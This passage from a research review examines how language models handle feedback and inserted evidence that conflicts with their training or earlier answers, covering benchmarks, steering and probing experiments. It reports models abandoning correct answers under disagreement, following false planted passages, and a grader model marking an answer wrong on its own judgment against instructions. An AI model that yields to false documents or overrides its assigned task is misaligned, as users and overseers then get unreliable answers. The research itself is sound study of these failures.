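| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 25.0 | 71.7 | 28.3 |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 28.0 | 62.8 | 30.8 |

Human labels agreed with o4-mini's in 96% of the cases checked, but some of the percentages are based on very few failures. The GPQA figures for Claude with thinking, for example, match 6/7 and 1/7, which suggests they cover only seven failures.

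The larger problem is that "resistance" may include inability, such as when a solver tries to follow a hint about a hard competition problem but gets the algebra wrong. The instructions to o4-mini had a separate category for problems that were too complicated for the solver, but the published results don't. On AIME, nothing fell under "other", so either o4-mini never chose that category or its cases were counted as resistance.

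A likely explanation for the paper's worst result is that the models couldn't do the arithmetic. No model passed 20% on base-16 multiplication after ten rounds, even though the feedback could include every intermediate product, leaving only the final sum to work out. A model that can't add reliably in base 16 will fail even if it revises its answer in response to the feedback.

Multiple-choice questions provide better evidence of real resistance to feedback. A GPQA question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. With binary feedback, Maverick still missed about 14% of the questions after ten rounds. Jiang and colleagues observed that models often stuck to one or two options even after learning that those options were wrong.

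Sometimes a model may also have good reason to resist feedback. In the paper's example, Llama 4 Scout had to name the crop that began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. It chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's work. The feedback hinted that another cereal came first but offered no supporting fact, and Scout chose wheat again. Most histories of the Green Revolution do start with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the answer key looks more likely to be at fault than the model.

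A cleaner test would give the model the same help with and without its earlier wrong answer. Let $s$ be its accuracy with the help alone and $r$ its accuracy when the wrong answer is also in the prefix. Then

$$1 - r = \underbrace{(1 - s)}_{\text{inability}} + \underbrace{(s - r)}_{\text{entrenchment}}$$

The search-agent experiment by Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly used this design. Nemotron's old error lowered its accuracy from 73.2% to 57.2%. Its 42.8% failure rate therefore consists of 26.8 points of inability and 16.0 points of entrenchment. *Feedback Friction* doesn't make this comparison, so it can't show how much of its gap is entrenchment.

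Feedback also works better when it tells the model what to fix. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised answers with known faults. On natural examples, a large model fixed the fault 89% of the time with feedback and 70% without it, while a small model fixed it 53% of the time with feedback and 26% without. On artificial examples, the large model reached 95.6% with feedback. These tasks are easier than solving an AIME problem from a hint, but the results show that a capable model usually acts on clear criticism.

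### Causes and remedies that fell short

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for the failures and found little support for any of them:

- **Confidence.** Models that gave their first answer a higher average token probability were more often right at first, but confidence didn't predict how much they improved.
- **Familiarity.** On questions about well-known and obscure entities, measured by Wikipedia page views, Llama 3.3 showed no consistent difference.
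- **Complexity.** Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit multiplication, although the longer problems are harder.
- **Particular questions.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. All three failed on 35.7% of the AIME problems that any of them missed, but on only 6.9% for GPQA.

These tests rule out only simple versions of each explanation. Average token probability is a rough measure of a model's confidence in its final answer, because the probabilities of most tokens in a long solution don't reflect that confidence. The overlap in failures is bound to be low when one of the models fails on very few questions.

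Changing how the models sampled answers helped only partly. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made answers more varied but rarely more correct. A better method drew 25 answers per round, discarded any final answer that the solver had already tried, and picked at random from the rest. This raised accuracy on every kind of task tested, but scores stayed below the ceiling. If all 25 answers had already failed, the method had to reuse one. On multiple-choice questions, repeated failure therefore means that in some rounds all 25 samples gave options that the model had already tried and been told were wrong.

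The models receive all of this feedback after completing an answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about inserting feedback mid-generation. Still, the old attempts remain in the prompt, and they may be part of why models keep a wrong answer.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured their effect directly in agents. When a tool call fails, most agent software keeps the call in the context and adds the error message. Gumaan compared the probability of the failed call before and after this happened. The change in its log-probability has two parts:

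$$\Delta = \Delta_{\text{copy}} + \Delta_{\text{meaning}}$$

In six small models, having a failed call and its error message in the context made the models more likely to repeat the call. Its probability among four candidate actions rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Copying, measured as the effect of having the call in the context with a neutral reply, accounted for 83% of the effect. The rest came from replacing the neutral reply with an error message. Telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help, but replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

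Deleting the failed call and trying again was the worst option, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. This is a concern for rollback, and Once-More also found that deleting a rejected passage isn't enough. However, the models in the failed-call tests had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the copying effect was weaker in the larger ones.

### Stubborn and easily swayed

Models don't simply cling to what they have written, because they are also prone to giving way, which means abandoning a correct course after receiving false information. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested both clinging and giving way in one experiment.

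Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice from a fictional model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The researchers controlled whether the adviser agreed, disagreed or said nothing, and whether Gemma saw its own first answer or "xx" in its place. They had recorded the probabilities behind the first answer, so they knew how confident Gemma had been even when its choice was hidden.

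When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85.0% of the time if its first answer was hidden, but only 39.2% if it was visible. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer.

The researchers compared Gemma's final confidence with that of an ideal observer who applies Bayes' rule. If $c$ is the confidence in the first answer and $a$ the adviser's accuracy, confidence after disagreement should be

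$$\frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a}$$

Someone who is 80% sure and hears disagreement from a 70% accurate adviser should still be about 63% sure, and keep the answer. When Gemma couldn't see its initial answer, it reacted to disagreement 2.58 times as strongly as an ideal observer would. In the example, a reaction of that size would lower confidence to about 37%. Gemma tended to switch even when the adviser was no better than chance, unless Gemma's initial confidence was above about 77%. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence changed by about the right amount.

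The table gives the average difference between Gemma's confidence in its first answer and the ideal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

Kumaran and colleagues propose two separate tendencies to explain these numbers, because no single bias fits them. Models favour their own answer when they can see it, and they overreact to contradiction. Stubbornness alone wouldn't explain the overreaction, nor would deference to others explain why models become more confident when they see their own answer. When the first answer is visible and the adviser disagrees, the two tendencies have opposite effects. Which is stronger depends on how sure the model was and how reliable the adviser is said to be. A statistical model with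 both tendencies, fitted to factual questions, also predicted Gemma's behaviour on multiple-choice maths problems.

Gemma kept a visible answer more often when the answer was presented as its own. When Gemma was told that the answer came from another model, it changed its mind about as often (33.2% of the time) as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). This agrees with the self-correction blind spot that Tsui measured. Gemma also wasn't merely copying the visible answer, because when the researchers replaced its right answer with a wrong one on a trivial task, it changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept answers more often when they could see them, although the researchers couldn't measure o1-preview's confidence.

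This account can explain why a model keeps one answer and drops another, but it doesn't explain everything in *Feedback Friction*. Gemma's confidence strongly predicted whether it would change its answer, whereas confidence didn't predict improvement in *Feedback Friction*. These results are compatible because a model can change its answer without correcting it. Dropping the wrong answer is enough when there are only two options, but on an AIME problem a model can drop one wrong answer after another and never reach the right one. The advice in Gemma's experiment was also just a letter with a percentage attached, and a model might weigh the reasons in a document or a verifier's objection differently.

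Jiang and colleagues suggest training models to be more receptive to feedback. That might make them less likely to keep wrong answers, but *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of learning from written feedback, warns that models trained on critiques may also learn to follow incorrect critiques. Gemma already overreacted to disagreement, so training it to accept more criticism could make it abandon more right answers.

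## Which wins when inserted evidence contradicts what the model learned in training?

An inserted document creates a context-memory conflict when it contradicts something the model learned in training, rather than something it has just written. For example, a controller might interrupt the Darwin answer with a passage that dates *The Origin of Species* to 1869, when the model learned 1859. The early experiments on such conflicts seem to disagree, since models ignored the passage in some and accepted almost anything in others.

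### How a conflict experiment works

Most of these experiments have three steps:

1. Researchers ask the model a question without any document and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a passage that supports a different answer.
3. They sort the new answers into memory (the model repeats its first answer), context (it gives the passage's answer) and other.

An early example comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. One of their questions asks who the US fought in World War I. The original passage says that the US declared war on Germany in April 1917, and they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan". A model that still answers Germany is using memory, and one that answers Taiwan is using the context. Anything else, such as Japan, counts as other. (Their first step differs slightly from the one above, because they kept the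 questions that the model answered correctly from the unaltered passage.)

To summarise many questions, they calculate how often memory wins when the model gives one of the two answers:

$$\text{memorization ratio} = \frac{m}{m + c}$$

Here $m$ is the share of original answers and $c$ is the share of substitutes. If 20% of answers are originals, 50% are substitutes and 30% are something else, the ratio is 20/70, or 29%. The ratio leaves out the last 30%, although those answers are usually wrong and the model answered those questions correctly before the swap.

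It is hard to establish that a conflict exists, because the model may be guessing and have no learned belief for the passage to contradict. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) adds a second question that asks the model to confirm its answer. It counts only confirmed wrong answers as conflicts, so the inserted passage is correct in each one. Most other experiments rely heavily on false passages, which are easy to produce in bulk. When a model follows a false passage, this suggests both that a correction could work and that a false document could do harm.

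### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a text-generating model from Google, to answer questions from a retrieved passage, then tested it on passages where the original answer had been replaced with a different one. The version trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the replacement answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news articles did so in up to 75%.

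But much of this "memory" came from the questions the model had just been trained on. The memorization ratio was 29.5% on those questions and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not come up in training. Models also learned to ignore passages if the ones they saw in training were often irrelevant. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a different model, trained with several passages per question, had a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA. The earlier models' tendency to stick to memorized answers therefore seems to be due in good part to how researchers trained them.

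Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected the passages too. Swapping a name can leave a text that contradicts itself, such as "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument". ChatGPT read that and answered Washington D.C. They therefore had ChatGPT write each false passage from scratch:

1. A model answers a question and writes a short passage of background. For example, it names Demis Hassabis as the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and describes his career there.
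2. The researchers choose another answer of the same type, such as Jeff Dean, and ChatGPT writes a passage in support of it.
3. A second model checks that each passage really supports its answer.
4. The first model answers again with its own passage in the prompt. If its answer changes, the researchers drop the question, because the model's knowledge of it wasn't firm.

The model then chose between the two answers and "uncertain". When all the evidence contradicted their memory, eight models had memorization ratios of 1.7% to 15.8% on PopQA, a set of questions about people, films, places and other entities. With swapped names, the same models kept to memory far more often, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. This comparison is better evidence than one between the two papers, because it changes the passage but keeps the same models, while the two papers used very different models.

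### Confidence and plausibility

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, varied how wrong the passage was. They collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, and altered the answer in each passage by different amounts. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document, and its answer then depended on the figure in the passage:

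| Dose in the passage (mg) | GPT-4o's answer (mg) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 20 |
| 12 | 20 |
| 30 (correct) | 30 |
| 45 | 45 |
| 300 | 20 |

GPT-4o accepted the right correction and a moderately wrong one but rejected the extreme values. Across the benchmark, models adopted a figure less often the further it was from the truth. A false date of 1869 for Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published in 1859, is therefore more likely to mislead a model than 1769.

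The model's confidence in its first answer also mattered, but less than one might expect. Wu, Wu and Zou measured it by the average probability of the answer's tokens, $p$, and fitted a straight line for each subject:

$$P(\text{adopts the passage's answer}) \approx a - b\,p$$

The slope $b$ was between 0.1 and 0.45, so a model that is 90% sure of its own answer would adopt the passage's answer only 4 to 18 percentage points less often than one that is 50% sure.

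When the model's original answer was right and the passage was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the wrong answer in 60.8% of cases and Claude Opus in 31.3%. When the original answer was wrong and the passage was right, all six models accepted the correction in 79% to 90% of cases and kept their old answer in only 4% to 7%. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because GPT-4o wrote the questions and answer key from web pages. One published example wrongly gives 49.45 as the Olympic record for the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating, a race that takes more than twelve minutes.

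Wu, Wu and Zou also used confidence to choose between the two answers. They ranked GPT-4o's confidence with and without the passage, each against other answers of the same kind, and took the answer with the higher rank. Accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but the rate of keeping a wrong answer against a correct passage rose from 2.1% to 8.5%. (These two rates use a different base from the 4% to 7% above.)

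### What the task calls for

Whether a model should follow the passage depends on the task. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, kept the conflicting facts the same and varied the task. Some tasks required the model to copy a sentence, some to answer only from the passage, and some to ignore the passage and answer from what it learned in training. Two others required it to report both sides.

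The contradictions also varied in plausibility. If a model had learned that boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible passage might attribute the grooves to the gravity of Mars, and an implausible one to a dance party.

Conflict between the passage and the model's knowledge hardly affected copying. When models had to answer only from the passage, all of them did worse if it contradicted their knowledge, and GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points with implausible passages. When GPT-5.2 had to answer only from memory, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.2 thus relied too much on whichever source it was supposed to ignore.

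The drop to 33.7% is less alarming than it seems because the plausible passages came from datasets of questions with two or more acceptable answers. The answer in the passage was often reasonable too, but the instructions defined the correct answer as the one the model had started with.

Sun and colleagues also tried making the passage more persuasive by adding an explanation of why it contradicted the other view. This improved answers to questions about the passage but worsened answers to questions about the model's own knowledge. Repeating the passage until it was equally long helped about as much or more, and did less harm. This suggests that repeating a correction may work as well as arguing for it.

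Conflicts between evidence and training also affect models used as verifiers. In one case, a passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache, and a model reported that advice. GPT-4o was supposed to judge only whether the response matched the reference answer, but it marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous. On 50 examples, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.79 between GPT-4o and human judges and 0.90 among the humans. A verifier could likewise reject a correct updated figure because it learned an older one.

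### An attempt to reconcile the results

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) proposes that earlier researchers were studying three different situations. If the model sees only a document, the document's quality should matter most. If the prefix also contains the model's own answer, the model's certainty should matter most. If the instruction names the source to use, the instruction should decide the outcome.

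The test paired each of 450 PopQA questions with one false sentence, such as a wrong name for a film's director. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. In the second column, the user's message quotes the model's earlier answer ("You said..."). In the third, that answer appears as the model's own previous turn. The last column covers 100 of the questions, with an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors.

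| Model | Document alone | Own answer quoted by user | Own answer as earlier turn | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 97.1 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 80.2 | 53.4 | 70.8 |

The prediction about instructions held best. Every model followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document, while the three closed models almost always resisted it when told to use their own knowledge. A random wrong name in one sentence, with a warning attached, is much easier to reject than a full passage with a defensible answer, which would explain the apparent inconsistency with GPT-5.2's 33.7% in *Task Matters*.

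The prediction about certainty held less well. It implies that when the document stands alone, models should follow it equally often for well-known and obscure facts. Four models did, but Llama followed it for 94.7% of obscure facts and only 72.0% of well-known ones. Jeripity Venkata also expected models to defend their wrong answers most firmly, but Llama did the opposite. When the user quoted its answer, it accepted the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other models showed no significant difference.

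Some of the drop in the third column may come from the notice "New source disagrees" rather than from the model's earlier answer, because the message after that answer also begins with this notice. DeepSeek's drop also overstates how often it gave the answer it learned in training, since it gave neither answer in 25.5% of cases.

The scheme is weaker as an account of the older papers. Jeripity Venkata attributes the gap between Longpre and colleagues' results and Xie and colleagues' results to the quality of their passages, but Jeripity Venkata's own experiments don't vary quality. Jeripity Venkata describes the gap as one between models that kept their answer 47% of the time and models that followed the passage 96% of the time. The 47% figure isn't in the main text of Longpre and colleagues' paper, and the 96% figure matches ChatGPT's result with two contradicting passages, not one. Jeripity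 Venkata also describes a contradiction between Xie and colleagues' paper and one credited to Augenstein, but the reference for the second leads back to Xie and colleagues' paper, which reports both findings.

### Well-known facts and facts that change

Several of these experiments found that models defend well-known facts more firmly. Jeripity Venkata measured popularity by monthly Wikipedia page views, $v$, and fitted

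$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta \ln(v + 1)$$

where $P$ is the probability that a model follows the document after giving its own answer. The slope $\beta$ was between -0.38 and -0.50, so the odds fell by 31% to 40% each time page views rose about 2.7-fold. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence for 94.6% of obscure facts and 71.0% of well-known ones. (The paper's discussion mistakenly gives the first figure for well-known facts.) For Gemini, the difference was only 1.5 points.

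This may partly measure whether a model had learned the fact at all. Without a document, the five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and if a model never learned who directed an obscure film, a document naming the director contradicts little that it learned in training.

According to Augenstein, how often a fact changes predicts whether a model will accept contradicting evidence better than popularity does. Models readily accepted a manipulated passage about a fact that never changes but resisted one about a fact that changes regularly. Users would want the opposite, since changing facts most need updating. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, the database behind many Wikipedia fact boxes. But that number counts edits to the whole entry, not just to the fact in question, and PopQA contains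 mostly stable facts.

### The wording around the conflict

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tests how stable such findings are across 31 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. The basic prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models tended to answer from memory more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the rate of memory answers. This is partly because the smaller models couldn't name the author of any of the books in the test, so they had no remembered answer to give instead of the false one.

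Popularity clearly mattered in 17 of the 31 models and not at all in the largest, Qwen3-32B. Training after the initial stage lowered the rate of answers from memory by an average of 12.7 points in the Qwen3 family but raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

The wording of the question had a larger effect than any of these. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital with the basic prompt, but gave it 95.0% of the time when the prompt ended in "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A ranking of models by how often they give the memorized answer could therefore change with the wording.

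Fouilhé and colleagues also test passage quality, which *Three Regimes* does not. Replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to follow it, by a median of 19 points. Length alone doesn't reliably have this effect. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question made one Pythia model follow the statement 93% of the time, up from 29%, but made Qwen3-4B follow it 28 points less often.

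All the models received plain text without chat markers and wrote at most ten tokens, so these rates don't describe a chat assistant or a reasoning model in normal use. The setup does resemble mid-generation insertion in that the model continues an unfinished text. The words it continues from may matter as much as the evidence, which would fit the effect of the guided wording in the interruption experiments.

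### Several passages at once

A search usually returns more than one document, and some may agree with the model. Xie and colleagues gave models different mixtures of supporting and contradicting passages. The table gives memorization ratios on PopQA.

| Passages for and against the model's answer | ChatGPT (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Llama 2 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
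| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0 | 50.3 | 21.6 |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0 | 65.4 | 58.4 |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.9 |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2 | 91.0 | 72.9 |

Models mostly gave the answer that most of the passages supported, but they also favored their original answer, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. GPT-4 kept its answer about half the time when two of three passages contradicted it. The bias was stronger for well-known subjects, where GPT-4 kept its answer 80% of the time with one passage on each side.

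They also cut one passage down to just its answer. ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time when both passages were complete, but only 18.8% when the contradicting passage was cut. Cutting the supporting passage instead made almost no difference. A one-line correction may be enough when nothing competes with it, as in the first column of Jeripity Venkata's results. It may be too little when the prefix already contains a full argument for the other answer.

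Extra documents can also weaken the effect of a document, whether it is correct or altered. When Wu, Wu and Zou added four related documents to an altered one, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2%. Adding related documents to a correct one lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3%. Irrelevant passages can displace a model's knowledge even when they don't contradict it. Given only one such passage, ChatGPT chose "uncertain" on 72.0% of the PopQA questions it had previously answered, and Llama 2 7B gave an answer from the passage on 92.4%.

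The order of the passages matters, but its effect varies by model. In Xie and colleagues' tests, PaLM2 and Llama 2 7B favoured whichever passage came last, while ChatGPT slightly favoured the first. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven newer models consistently favoured earlier evidence. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also describes early text as an anchor. It reports that models changed their answers much less often once the context contained evidence for both sides, even though they detected the conflict more than 89.8% of the time.

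Reasoning models seem to handle conflicting evidence somewhat better than ordinary instruction-following models. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), such evidence lowered every model's scores, but reasoning models did better in most of the conflicts tested.

### Real documents

Researchers wrote or altered most of these passages to create a conflict. Augenstein's group instead built a dataset, DRUID, from real claims and the web pages that a search finds for them. These pages rarely contradicted a model's knowledge directly, and models resisted the evidence less than synthetic tests suggest. Models relied most on pages that resembled the query and on fact-checking sites, perhaps because those sites address a claim directly and assertively. They were less faithful to long documents.

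According to Sun and colleagues' summary, *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) likewise found that models update their answers more reliably with real documents, but that a model was more likely to keep its old answer if that answer appeared anywhere in the document, even in passing. Corrections often contain the old answer, as in "published in 1859, not 1869". Stating only the right year may be safer, although none of these experiments compared the two wordings directly.

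### When the model has already answered

Nearly all of these experiments supply the passage before the model starts writing. An inserted passage arrives later, when the model has already written text supporting its answer. The closest parallel in Xie and colleagues' results is the row with one passage on each side, because the model had written the passage supporting its answer itself. If a partial answer has the same effect as that passage, mid-generation insertion will work less well than the very low ratios in the first row would lead us to expect. The parallel isn't exact, since the model received its own text as a document rather than as something it had said.

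A few experiments do put the answer before the evidence. In Jeripity Venkata's, an earlier turn containing an answer lowered the rate at which Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document by about 14 points, though the flaw in the wording may have affected this result. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) uses the same order and has the model reason step by step about the document before its final answer. In both experiments, software inserted a complete earlier answer into the conversation. In two more experiments, described in earlier sections, Gemma changed a visible answer much less often than a hidden one, and three of the four models given back their own wrong answers with the right passage almost always dropped them.

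*Not One Belief* (2026) first asked models the same question again to exclude errors that a second attempt would fix without evidence. Inserted evidence corrected the remaining errors only when it contained the answer itself. For example, if a model had learned the wrong date for *On the Origin of Species*, a passage that gives the year 1859 might correct it, but one that says only that the book came out 50 years after Darwin's birth might not.

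The most relevant result for open reasoning traces is still the Volvo one, in which models followed an invented fact about the company's home country more often when it was in the trace than when it was in the prompt. The fact contradicted what the models had learned, but it was inserted when the trace mentioned Volvo, possibly before the model had named a country.

Several of these effects probably hold in the same direction when evidence is inserted partway through the output. A passage should work better if it is plausible, states the answer outright and comes with an instruction to give it priority. The reported percentages don't transfer, because they change with the question's wording, the number of passages and where the model's own answer appears. None of these experiments measures the effect of timing, because none inserts the same contradicting passage before the model starts, halfway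 through its reasoning and after its answer.

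## What inside the model settles the conflict, and can the balance be shifted?

When a document contradicts what a model learned, the wording of the prompt can change which one the model follows. Researchers have also tried to change this from inside the model, by finding the parts of the network that favour one source or by adjusting the scores the model uses to pick each token.

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, processes text in layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The numbers computed in these layers are called activations. Every head and block adds its output to a list of numbers kept for each token, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score, called a logit,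 for each possible next token. Because the outputs are added together, researchers can calculate how much a single head contributes directly to a given token's logit.

### Heads that favour memory or the document

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, did this for prompts in which a false sentence makes London the capital of Poland. For each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, they calculated

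$$\Delta_h = o_h \cdot u_{\text{Warsaw}} - o_h \cdot u_{\text{London}}$$

where $o_h$ is what head $h$ adds to the stream and $u$ is the vector that converts the stream into the logit for a city. A positive value means that the head favours the memorised answer. They ran 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the false sentence, and looked for heads that consistently pushed one way. They called these memory heads and in-context heads.

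This calculation alone doesn't show that a head affects the answer, because later layers might cancel what the head adds. Yu and colleagues multiplied the information a head copies by a factor $\alpha$ and ran the model again. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 switches the head off and a negative factor reverses its contribution. With $\alpha$ set to -0.7 for one memory head, answers from the false sentence rose from 26% to 86% over 62,992 prompts, and memorised answers fell from 43% to 4%.

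The head can therefore control the answer, but reversing it shows less about what it does in normal use. Amplifying the same head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%, so recall must also depend on other components. The head promotes place names in general, and the intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, where memorised answers and answers from the context both became rarer. Yu and colleagues seem to have found part of the mechanism for recalling capitals, rather than a general mechanism for choosing between memory and context.

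### Heads that change roles

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) proposed that memory heads and context heads are mutually exclusive, so that removing one group would make the model rely on the other. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this on a wider set of prompts, the ParaConflict benchmark. It covers six kinds of fact, including capitals, book authors and company founders. Each prompt has no conflict, a single false sentence, or a fluent passage supporting the false answer.

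They measured the effect of a component $M$ as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(M = \alpha M)\big) - P(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer of interest, and "do" means that the researchers set the component's output themselves. With $\alpha = 0$, they remove the component.

In Gemma 2B, they took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital after a single false sentence. After a fluent passage, removing two of the four had the opposite effect. For one head, the change in probability went from +0.13 to -0.17. (The paper calls these "context heads", although removing them after a single sentence helped the context's answer. The reversal is the same under either label.)

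The effects of removing heads weren't additive either. After a fluent passage, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the most effective head raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Each head works on a stream that earlier heads have changed, so removing an early head can alter what a later one does.

Damage to the model may be enough to explain part of the reversal. After a fluent passage, the model almost never gives the memorised answer, so nearly any disturbance can only make that answer more likely. Without a conflict, the model usually gives the memorised answer, so a disturbance tends to make it less likely. Removing whole layers had both effects. The experiments show that removing a head has different effects in different prompts, but not necessarily that the head has taken on a new function.

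Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", to cope with both problems:

1. On four example facts, they test heads under every type of conflict and keep about five that never push the wrong way.
2. The model runs once without changes, and the controller saves those heads' outputs.
3. The model runs again, and the controller adds scaled copies of the saved outputs at the same heads.

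The saved outputs come from an undisturbed run, so changing an early head can't affect what the controller adds at a later one. The table shows how often Gemma 2B gave the correct memorised answer, averaged over the six kinds of fact.

| Method | No conflict (%) | One false sentence (%) | Fluent false passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Prompt to answer from memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
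| Removing heads (the 2024 method) | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| JuICE with a single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |

Li and colleagues chose the heads using only facts about capitals, but the method also worked on the other kinds of fact, unlike Yu and colleagues' single head. JuICE can also make a model rely more on the context. On five datasets where the correct answer follows the context, it raised Gemma's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2%. But someone has to choose whether to favour the context or what the model learned in training, and a setting that protects the model from a false passage would also block a correction. The tests used base models with at most 8 billion parameters and mostly required short answers.

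Fouilhé and colleagues looked at where in the network the memorised and supplied answers separate. They applied the model's final scoring step to the residual stream after each layer, a technique known as the logit lens. In every model family tested, a clear gap between the two answers appeared only in the second half of the layers. This evidence is descriptive and doesn't identify which components produce the gap.

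### Detecting and steering conflicts in code

Code makes a more practical test, because libraries change after a model's training ends. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters solve short Python problems, and noted which functions and operators each solution used. They then repeated each problem with a notice that one of these no longer existed. If a solution used `sorted`, for example, the notice might say that Python had removed `sorted` or had replaced it with an identical function called `new_sorted`.

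The models mostly ignored the notices. The largest one still used the removed function in 82.6% of its answers and a removed operator in 89.4%. When the notice named a replacement, the model used only the old function in 52.2% of answers, only the new one in 25.7%, and both in 13.8%. Correct code that followed the notice made up 14.1% of all answers whether or not the notice named a replacement. Bae and colleagues still suggest that naming one may do harm, because a smaller share of the answers that followed the notice were correct when it did.

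To detect conflicts, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at one layer:

$$P(\text{conflict} \mid h_\ell) = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for the first token of the answer, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Within one domain, the probes were nearly perfect by the last layer. On questions about capitals and Olympic winners, their accuracy rose from about 67% in the first layer to between 97% and 99% in the last. On code, it reached 100% well before the last layer.

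The paper describes the probes as predicting whether an answer draws on memory or on the prompt, but they may instead have learned to recognise a conflicting prompt, perhaps partly by its wording. The listed data consist of prompts with conflicting statements and prompts with true ones, and always guessing "conflict" on the factual questions would score about 67%, the same as the first-layer probe.

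A probe that detects conflict in general should also work on a new domain. When Bae and colleagues trained probes on the factual questions and tested them on code, accuracy was close to 50% in most layers, the same as guessing. The paper's headline figure of 80.65% comes from layer 20 of the largest model. Two layers later, accuracy was back at 50%, and a more flexible classifier also scored 50% at layer 20. In one layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, the probe was right only 28.4% of the time, so it mostly had the labels backwards. A developer would need labelled examples from the new domain to know which layer to trust.

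Bae and colleagues then tried to steer the models by adding a vector $s$ to the stream or subtracting it. To compute $s$, they took the average difference between activations on prompts with and without a conflict and kept only the component along the probe's weights. They measured success as the share of answers that switched to the desired source, out of those that had not already followed it.

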